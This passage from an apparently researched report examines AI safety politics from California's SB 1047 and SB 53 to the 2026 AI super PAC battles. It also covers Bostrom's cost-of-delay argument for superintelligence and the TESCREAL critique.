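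### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would help the state develop guardrails for AI. The resulting working group published a report in June 2025 recommending that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that governments gather evidence through incident reports and whistleblowers.

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025) lists its subject as CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers. The Senate had approved the bill 37–0 by the time of that analysis, before Wiener added the main duties for developers, so the vote cannot be compared directly with the 32–1 vote on SB 1047. Wiener drew on the experts' report when he expanded the bill that summer, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

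| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut models down, obtain outside audits, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents |
| Companies covered | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
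| Liability | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, where there was harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Expert report | None | Report of the governor's working group, which Li co-led |
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
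| Companies' positions | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI and Meta were much less hostile |
| Public branding | "Safe and Secure Innovation", with a focus on preventing catastrophe | "Transparency", with a focus on disclosure and trust |

Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that took $100 million of computing power could have cost its developer up to $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. For a model that took $1 billion, the limit would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. SB 53 also does not require developers to withhold dangerous models or undergo audits. It mostly requires companies to publish and follow safety plans, which many of them had already promised to write.

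Some supporters thought SB 1047 had not required much more. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, TheZvi wrote that its safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. But companies had good reason to care about the rest of the bill, because a developer can plan for a duty to publish documents much more easily than for a lawsuit over what a stranger did with its model.

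### Why the two bills are a poor experiment

SB 53's greater success doesn't show whether EA's reputation or liability sank SB 1047, because a milder bill with less controversial sponsors would be expected to do better in either case. Every row of the table changed between the two bills, and so did the circumstances. By September 2025, another year of AI progress had made the risks easier to take seriously. Congress had considered blocking state AI laws but had not passed an AI law of its own, which weakened the case for waiting. Newsom had also promised to work on a better bill and would have looked insincere if he had vetoed that too. Adding New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that later drew the attention of accelerationist super PACs, would make the comparison harder because it involved a different legislature and governor.

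SB 53 also kept much of SB 1047's connection to EA. Nathan Calvin, who had lobbied for SB 1047 as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, worked on SB 53 at Encode. Two of the three original sponsors returned, as did Wiener, whom Ball had accused of being under EA's influence for years. Critics could have used much of the same evidence to call SB 53 an EA bill. If the association were enough to defeat a bill in Sacramento, SB 53 would probably have struggled to pass.

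The behaviour of individual critics is more informative than the two outcomes. Ball, who had made the fullest case against SB 1047's EA backers, knew who had drafted SB 53 and still praised them in September 2025 for their restraint and their respect for technical reality. Li opposed SB 1047, then helped lead the group whose report SB 53 drew on. Both appear to have cared more about the content of the rules than about their supporters' associations.

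A less visible EA connection may still have had a smaller effect, by making it easier for Newsom to sign the bill and for companies to accept the law without seeming to give in to "doomers". Li's involvement probably helped in the same way, since a bill that draws on a report by one of SB 1047's best-known critics is hard to dismiss as the work of EA. But her working group also changed what the bill asked for, so the effect of Li's name can't be separated from the effect of the group's advice. Safety advocates later looked for new messengers more deliberately.

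The EA-backed SB 1047 also deserves some credit for SB 53. The legislature had just passed a bill that most Californians supported, so Newsom had to do something after vetoing it, and he convened the working group. Without SB 1047, Wiener might have had no expert report to use in 2025.

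## The accelerationist campaign against AI regulation, 2023–2026

Some of the investors who fought SB 1047 in California later funded a national campaign against strict AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway both gave to Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its allies in Washington often called their opponents "doomers". By November 2026 the campaign had done poorly in the few close general-election races it entered, and Congress had not overridden state AI laws. AI safety advocates had also raised election money with help from Anthropic, which exposed them to the charge that a company building frontier models was paying for rules that suited it.

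### From online posts to Congress

The online accelerationist movement, e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users. They held that technological growth is good, that markets should drive it as fast as possible, and that attempts to slow it usually do more harm than the technology would. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the person behind the best-known account, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with a computing start-up.

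Two months earlier, Marc Andreessen had brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that innovation is the ultimate solution to social problems and that regulations are obstacles to overcome (as summarised by Fortune, 2025). He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas holding progress back, and named Beff Jezos as one of techno-optimism's "patron saints". His firm invests in OpenAI, so he had financial as well as philosophical reasons to want light regulation.

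Accelerationists' main goal in Congress was preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the removal, arguing that the ban would leave children, musicians and conservatives unprotected. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected to it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. But the objections that defeated the ban were mostly about states' powers and present harms, so "doomers" is a poor description of the senators who voted against it.

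Republicans tried again to override state AI laws and failed "several times", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). House majority leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding them was still "going to be the foundation of anything we do".

### The "doomer" label and the GAIN AI Act

In autumn 2025 the chip designer Nvidia used the label against the GAIN AI Act, a bill that had little to do with human extinction. Senator Jim Banks, a conservative Republican from Indiana, proposed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American companies before selling them to China and certain other countries (Transformer, *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*). Banks said it would help America "beat China in the artificial intelligence race" (Senator Jim Banks's office,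 2025), and promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First amendment".

Nvidia, which stood to make up to $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year, opposed the GAIN AI Act. Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* reported that the company compared the bill to Biden's rescinded rule on chip exports, which it described as "based on doomer science fiction", and accused "pundits" of "feeding fake news to Congress". Nvidia's lobbyists portrayed the bill as left-wing paranoia, which surprised the Republicans who supported it.

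Attributing the bill to "doomers" draws attention away from the factual question of whether American firms really have to wait behind Chinese ones for chips. Nvidia said its foreign sales "do not deprive US customers of anything", but a senator who accepts that the bill comes from doomers no longer needs to ask whether that is true. The word also works as a party cue of the kind Cohen studied, because it presents the bill to Republicans as belonging to the other side. It is difficult to present the bill that way when its sponsor is a guest on Bannon's show.

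The label had some basis, since Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, also lobbied for the bill. Yet its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, based his case on the scarcity of chips. In a statement carried by Gizmodo, he told reporters that the United States could not use any chip that a company sold abroad. Microsoft also supported the bill and had an obvious interest in getting chips first.

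Opponents of the GAIN AI Act had serious arguments that did not depend on the label. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to drop the bill, and the administration feared that it would undermine a strategy of selling American chips around the world, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

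The Senate passed the defence bill with the amendment on 9 October. The House version had no such provision, as Brookings noted, and negotiators left it out of the final act. Opposition from the White House and lobbying by Nvidia are enough to explain the omission. Banks complained to the Daily Caller News Foundation that Nvidia was spending "literally millions of dollars" in Washington.

In January 2026 the administration issued a rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip that, according to Senator Jim Banks, "incorporated much of GAIN AI" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the administration adopted much of a supposedly doomer policy about four months after Sacks had campaigned against it. The label may have given some senators an excuse to oppose the bill, but it did not make the policy politically impossible.

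### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks applied the charge to public opinion, writing on X that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion on propaganda. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

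Sacks's account of the funding relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who had mapped hundreds of organisations that wanted strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest, and she called the result "a top down" movement.

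Open Philanthropy replied that most of its work assumed technology was good for people, and that leaders in both parties saw AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the public's worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He added that a risk is no less serious because rich people agree it exists.

Weiss-Blatt's description of the funding is broadly right, and Coefficient Giving's published grants support it. Sacks's claim about the funding's effect is much weaker. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers efforts to study AI risk as well as campaigns about it, and a grant for a technical paper is unlikely to change a voter's mind. For most of the past decade, safety donors focused on persuading elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on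 humanity*. They turned to mass audiences only recently. All the videos on the British campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, though a single video it sponsored elsewhere reached 1.6 million.

The Seismic Foundation, a marketing group that works on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. If EA money had created the distrust, existential risk, the donors' main worry, should have ranked first. Comparing China with America cannot settle whether the money created it, since the two countries differ in far more than EA funding. Donors could still have influenced public opinion indirectly, through the journalists and officials they persuaded. Weiss-Blatt's map would be a good place to start looking for such an effect, but nobody seems to have measured one.

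Sacks has since left his post and started his own AI super PAC. The administration, including senior officials, renewed the attack on EA in September 2026.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding its allies in both parties and punishing critics.

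Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute regards Andreessen's manifesto as the philosophy behind the group, but the group used milder language in public, calling for "sensible guardrails" and one national standard. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, still described their opponents in terms similar to Sacks's, as "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment".

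Public First, a competing network that Carson helped to found, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm on condition that the money not go to elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. Even with that condition, Anthropic's gift could support campaigns indirectly, because paying for a group's educational work can free other donors' money for elections. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so Anthropic's gift is public only because Anthropic announced it.

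The two networks disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "natural" if Congress passed comprehensive rules. Leading the Future supports New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But it backed the law only after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the reporting duties and cut the penalties.

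### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, had sponsored the stronger version of the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary of June 2026. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and other groups, including one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total on his side to $18–19 million.

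Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With 85% of votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had defeated the candidate it opposed, though it did not publicly celebrate. It gained little in policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

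Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before they began, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin was on Bores's side, but Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, also said he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was secretly working with Bores, who was better known in the district than ever.

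The polls give this theory less support. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports a poll that Leading the Future released in March, after its network had spent nearly $2 million on attack advertisements. The poll put Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%, though Carson insisted that Bores was leading. If the poll was accurate, Bores gained 24 points by June and Lasher gained 33, although no AI company had targeted Lasher. Lasher had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, and Bores had millions from the safety groups. The attacks made Bores famous, and some donors probably gave because of them, but no one can separate the effect of the backlash from that of the advertising that supported him.

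Defeating Bores was also meant as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly a signal about the consequences of regulating AI without the industry. There is little sign that the warning worked. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his state senate race on the day of the New York primary. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had made AI super PAC money a campaign theme.

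### Whether the money became a liability

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's. These records are weak evidence of the groups' influence, because both mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) concluded that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs won all the races they were bound to win, but that most of the money they spent on competitive races went to the losing side. Much of that money came from cryptocurrency groups, so her totals overstate how badly the AI groups did.

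Leading the Future then became cautious. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count in late October. Results in some of the most closely fought races were mixed:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
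| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
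| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |

The South Carolina race is the strongest argument that the money is a liability. Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and made the industry's support for Graham a campaign issue. Voters elsewhere rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same day, according to Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

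But Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In Florida, a Democrat backed by the accelerationists beat a Republican backed by the safety groups. Party seems to have mattered far more than the source of the money. The ballot measures were not an endorsement of AI safety, since people often oppose data centres because of electricity bills or water, and AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues by importance in a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

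Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) provides better evidence of how voters react when they know who is funding a candidate. In an April poll, people choosing between hypothetical candidates were much less likely to pick one backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules. The poll is close to the missing experiment on EA, but it described each backer's aims instead of naming the backer. Only 9% of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, so its support, like EA's, could do a candidate much harm only if an opponent explained to voters what the group was.

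The damage was clearer among insiders. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that a coalition of advocacy groups asked Democrats in April to refuse Leading the Future's support, and that the super PAC had more success in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. OpenAI then distanced itself from the super PAC, which its president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund. This suggests that the association was hurting the company. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published three weeks before the New York primary, stressed that Brockman had donated as a private citizen and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". By October Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

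### Safety-minded companies and the charge of self-interest

Super PACs backed by Meta and by figures close to OpenAI and Trump accuse the safety community of promoting rules that will favour Anthropic, which warns of AI catastrophe while building frontier models. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their competitors, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its early investors, so critics can present the company, its backers and independent safety groups as a single interest group.

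Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three accusations and calls them all "clearly false". The first is that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that talk of extinction distracts people from plagiarism and water use. The third, and most popular, is regulatory capture, in which only a few well-connected companies end up with permission to build a supposedly dangerous product.

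He first points out that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company.

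His other main argument is that the companies' leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence in a long debate with other safety enthusiasts in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

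This refutes the idea that companies invented the fear to sell chatbots. Some of the survey's respondents may have answered because they were already worried, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That report is compatible with the survey, since a researcher can reject imminent doom and still see a 10% chance of eventual catastrophe. Sacks blames doomers for Americans' dislike of AI, which also undermines the idea that the fear is advertising. OpenAI's investors have spent millions opposing people who repeat the doomers' warnings, which they would have had little reason to do if the warnings were good marketing.

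The charge of distraction looks weak after an election in which data centres were a major issue. But legislators' time is limited, and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy says money for the two AI camps has polarised the field at the expense of civil rights.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss because it does not require anyone to lie. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales served both Baptists, who supported them out of conviction, and bootleggers, who gained customers. A chief executive can likewise sincerely fear AI and also favour rules that happen to burden competitors more. Alexander's evidence about what people believed in 2013 therefore cannot refute the charge, which is better judged by what the companies have lobbied for.

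The best evidence for regulatory capture is Altman's proposal to the Senate in May 2023 that the government license powerful models, which would have suited a company that already had lawyers and a safety team. But two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, but the law's heaviest duties fall on large developers, including Anthropic. Because Anthropic had already adopted most of the required practices, complying probably cost it less than it cost some of its large competitors, but this advantage was small compared with what a licensing system could have given it. Leading the Future's donors have also spent heavily to influence the rules for an industry they invest in.

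Some of the criticism most awkward for Anthropic comes from people who share its fears. In 2017 Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped companies would cooperate, but four years later he left OpenAI to co-found a competitor. Anthropic's defenders argue that careful developers need to be at the frontier to influence how others behave, but each new competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates are trying to help the companies, but he sees "a real risk" that many are "too cozy" with them and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

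These ties hurt independent advocates whatever Anthropic's motives are. Anthropic's gift to Public First let opponents allege a financial conflict of interest, and such allegations did real damage in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. He probably overstates Anthropic's role, since Andreessen Horowitz was already fighting SB 1047 in 2024, before Anthropic gave the bill even qualified support.

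## Longevity research and the cost of delay

There is little direct evidence that ties to longevity research have helped or hurt any AI safety proposal. There seems to be no published case of a legislator or official treating a proposal differently because its supporters also wanted to defeat ageing. Longevity research matters to the debate mainly because it provides a reason to hurry. If advanced AI could cure ageing, each year spent slowing it down might mean tens of millions more deaths. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument, and it surprised people who knew Bostrom for his warnings about AI.

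### What the two movements share

Both movements draw on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, took part in transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s. The movements also share some donors, such as Vitalik Buterin, one of the AI safety donors on Weiss-Blatt's list, who has also funded ageing research.

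The heads of AI companies often promise longer lives. Dario Amodei has said that by 2035 AI could cure cancers and let people live twice as long. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to give people "something inspiring to fight for". If he is right, linking safety proposals to longevity research could make them more popular.

In *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026), David Wood, executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, supports AI regulation and selective pauses, but expects a campaign based on fear and sacrifice to struggle. He hypothesises that people who despair of curing ageing through ordinary research tolerate more risk from AI because they see superintelligence as their only chance. If he is right, progress against ageing should make them more cautious.

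Wood's foundation wants to provide that progress by at least doubling the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice. Its first project, which combined four treatments, fell short, and the next will combine eight. Wood is asking for donations, so he has an interest in people accepting the hypothesis. He offers no data on whether news about mice changes anyone's opinion of AI. *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI* makes a similar proposal, which it describes as speculation. It says evidence is hard to get because few people openly admit to wanting to live forever.

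### Bostrom's argument for moving quickly

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

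He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit on x would be 33%.

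The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it does not mean that people should accept such a risk if they could wait. Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and calculates the delay that gives people the longest expected lives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
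| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely reduces the risk, people die during the delay with little benefit in return.

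The results depend on what people value. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life at 3% a year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If people also value extra years less when they already have many, the best delay is 1.1 years.

Bostrom then assumes that researchers will make their fastest progress on safety once they have a finished system to study. On that assumption, the best plan in many cases is to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, notes that critics might compare this plan to catching a falling knife, because a pause that comes slightly too late is useless.

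Bostrom also lists ways campaigning for a pause could backfire. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. AI companies might close ranks and marginalise safety researchers. These are predictions about how people would receive safety proposals, but he doesn't test them against any actual campaign.

### A simpler calculation

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion. If a successful superintelligence would end all deaths at once and a failed one would kill everybody, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of existing people. The delay would therefore save lives overall only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

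Changing one assumption at a time gives different thresholds:

| Changed assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| The risk of extinction starts at 50% | 0.4 points |
| AI adds only 20 years to each life | 0.25 points |
| Other medical progress halves deaths during the delay | 0.4 points |
| A failed launch kills only half of humanity | 1.5 points |
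| AI would also end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.85 points |
| Ten future people count for every person alive | 0.07 points |

The threshold falls when the starting risk is high because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. In the 20-year case, a year's delay means that 0.75% of people lose 20 years each, an average of 0.15 years per person. Each person would lose 60 years to extinction, and 0.15 is 0.25% of 60.

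A lag between the launch and the cures would make little difference, since a year's delay would still postpone the cures by a year. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, or slightly more because the people alive today would be older by then.

Counting future generations changes the result most. Ordinary deaths then matter much less, and the main reason not to wait may be the chance that something else destroys humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the danger from AI is high compared with dangers that superintelligence might help to prevent, such as engineered pathogens. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few per cent could still be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own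 survival should accept an even higher risk. An executive who hopes to live for centuries might therefore want to launch AGI sooner than is good for everyone else.

Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than the simple calculation does. He converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the current rate of 0.75%. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk. That is barely enough to offset the deaths in his model, but far more than enough to offset deaths at the current rate. With realistic death rates, waiting would remain worthwhile for about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk would be about 7% after those ten years.

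People who agree about the value of longer life can still disagree about delay because they disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% should support a year's delay only if it would remove about three-quarters of that risk, while for someone who thinks the risk is 20%, removing about 3% of it would be enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

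### The critics' objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, whose importance Bostrom had spent much of his career defending. Bostrom also treats people's interests mainly as the length and quality of their own lives, although he considers their concern for relatives. He expects those concerns roughly to cancel out, because the old may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want haste for their parents' sake. Häggström replies that this still excludes anyone who cares about people not yet born.

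Häggström also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He predicts that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but he cites no survey. Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient chooses an operation for himself, while the developers of superintelligence would be choosing for everyone.

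Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had similar disagreements. One argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. Another replied that falling birth rates suggest most people care much more about their living families than about distant descendants. Both may be partly right, because someone can care less about future people and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

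In the same discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that its implications are worth working out. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, he agreed this was "plausible". Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. Anthropic's Jack Clark summarised it in his newsletter, but there is no sign that it changed the company's plans.

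The cost-of-delay argument is strongest against a permanent ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September 2026 bill that would impose such a ban and create a federal department to police the industry. If only superintelligence can cure ageing, a lasting ban would deny the cure to everyone now alive. The argument is much weaker against most safety laws. A three-month wait for testing would need to cut the risk by only about 0.2 points to justify the delay, and a disclosure law such as SB 53 need not delay anything.

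Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would make much longer delays reasonable. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that such treatments would soon arrive. This supports Wood's idea that longevity research could reduce the pressure to rush, though Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the treatments are.

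### The TESCREAL argument

Some critics see the links between longevity, effective altruism (EA) and AI as signs of a single ideology. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early form of transhumanism with great faith in technological progress. Singularitarians expect superintelligent AI to transform the world, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through space. Defeating ageing is a central transhumanist aim, though the acronym has no separate letter for longevity research.

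In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of these ideas, which they trace to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the AGI movement and lead to systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They also argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers avoid accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols.

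The shared history is a poor guide to what people want governments to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both come from transhumanism, but Bostrom wants to move quickly towards superintelligence and Yudkowsky wants to ban it. Wood wants to cure ageing and also supports AI regulation. Globaia warns in its online guide to the paper that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views it describes, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

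The charge of avoiding accountability fits some companies better than it fits independent safety advocates. The EA-linked sponsors of SB 1047, for instance, were trying to hold developers accountable. Gebru and Torres also agree with many of the people they criticise, including Yudkowsky, that companies shouldn't build AGI now. A warning that AI is dangerous could still be true even if the idea behind it has an ugly origin.

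Similar criticism has appeared in the press. In March 2023 more than 1,100 public figures signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported critics' view that the signatories had missed the point. It also said that longtermists think humans must do "whatever is necessary to achieve a techno-utopia". This could easily have made readers suspicious of the letter, though developers already had strong commercial reasons to ignore it.

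It is unclear whether any policymaker has taken up the TESCREAL argument. Truthdig's event with Gebru and Torres, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, opened with the claim that these ideologies increasingly influence policy debates, but that claim is about the ideologies' influence, not their critics'. The best-documented political attacks, from Ted Cruz and David Sacks, pointed to grants and donors, which are much easier to explain than seven overlapping philosophies. Even Torres began a September 2026 attack on EA with scandals about money, including the $18.5 million that an EA organisation reportedly spent on an Oxfordshire mansion.

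The argument would also be awkward for Sacks and his allies, since Gebru and Torres oppose the whole project of building AGI.

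## Experiments on radical flanks in other movements

Voters who have never heard of effective altruism (EA) or longevity research may still judge AI safety advocates by the most extreme people who share their cause. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect, which is positive if a movement's radicals raise support for its moderates and negative if they lower it. Experiments on animal rights and climate groups mostly find that radical tactics greatly reduce support for the radicals and slightly increase support for the moderates. There seems to be no such experiment on AI.

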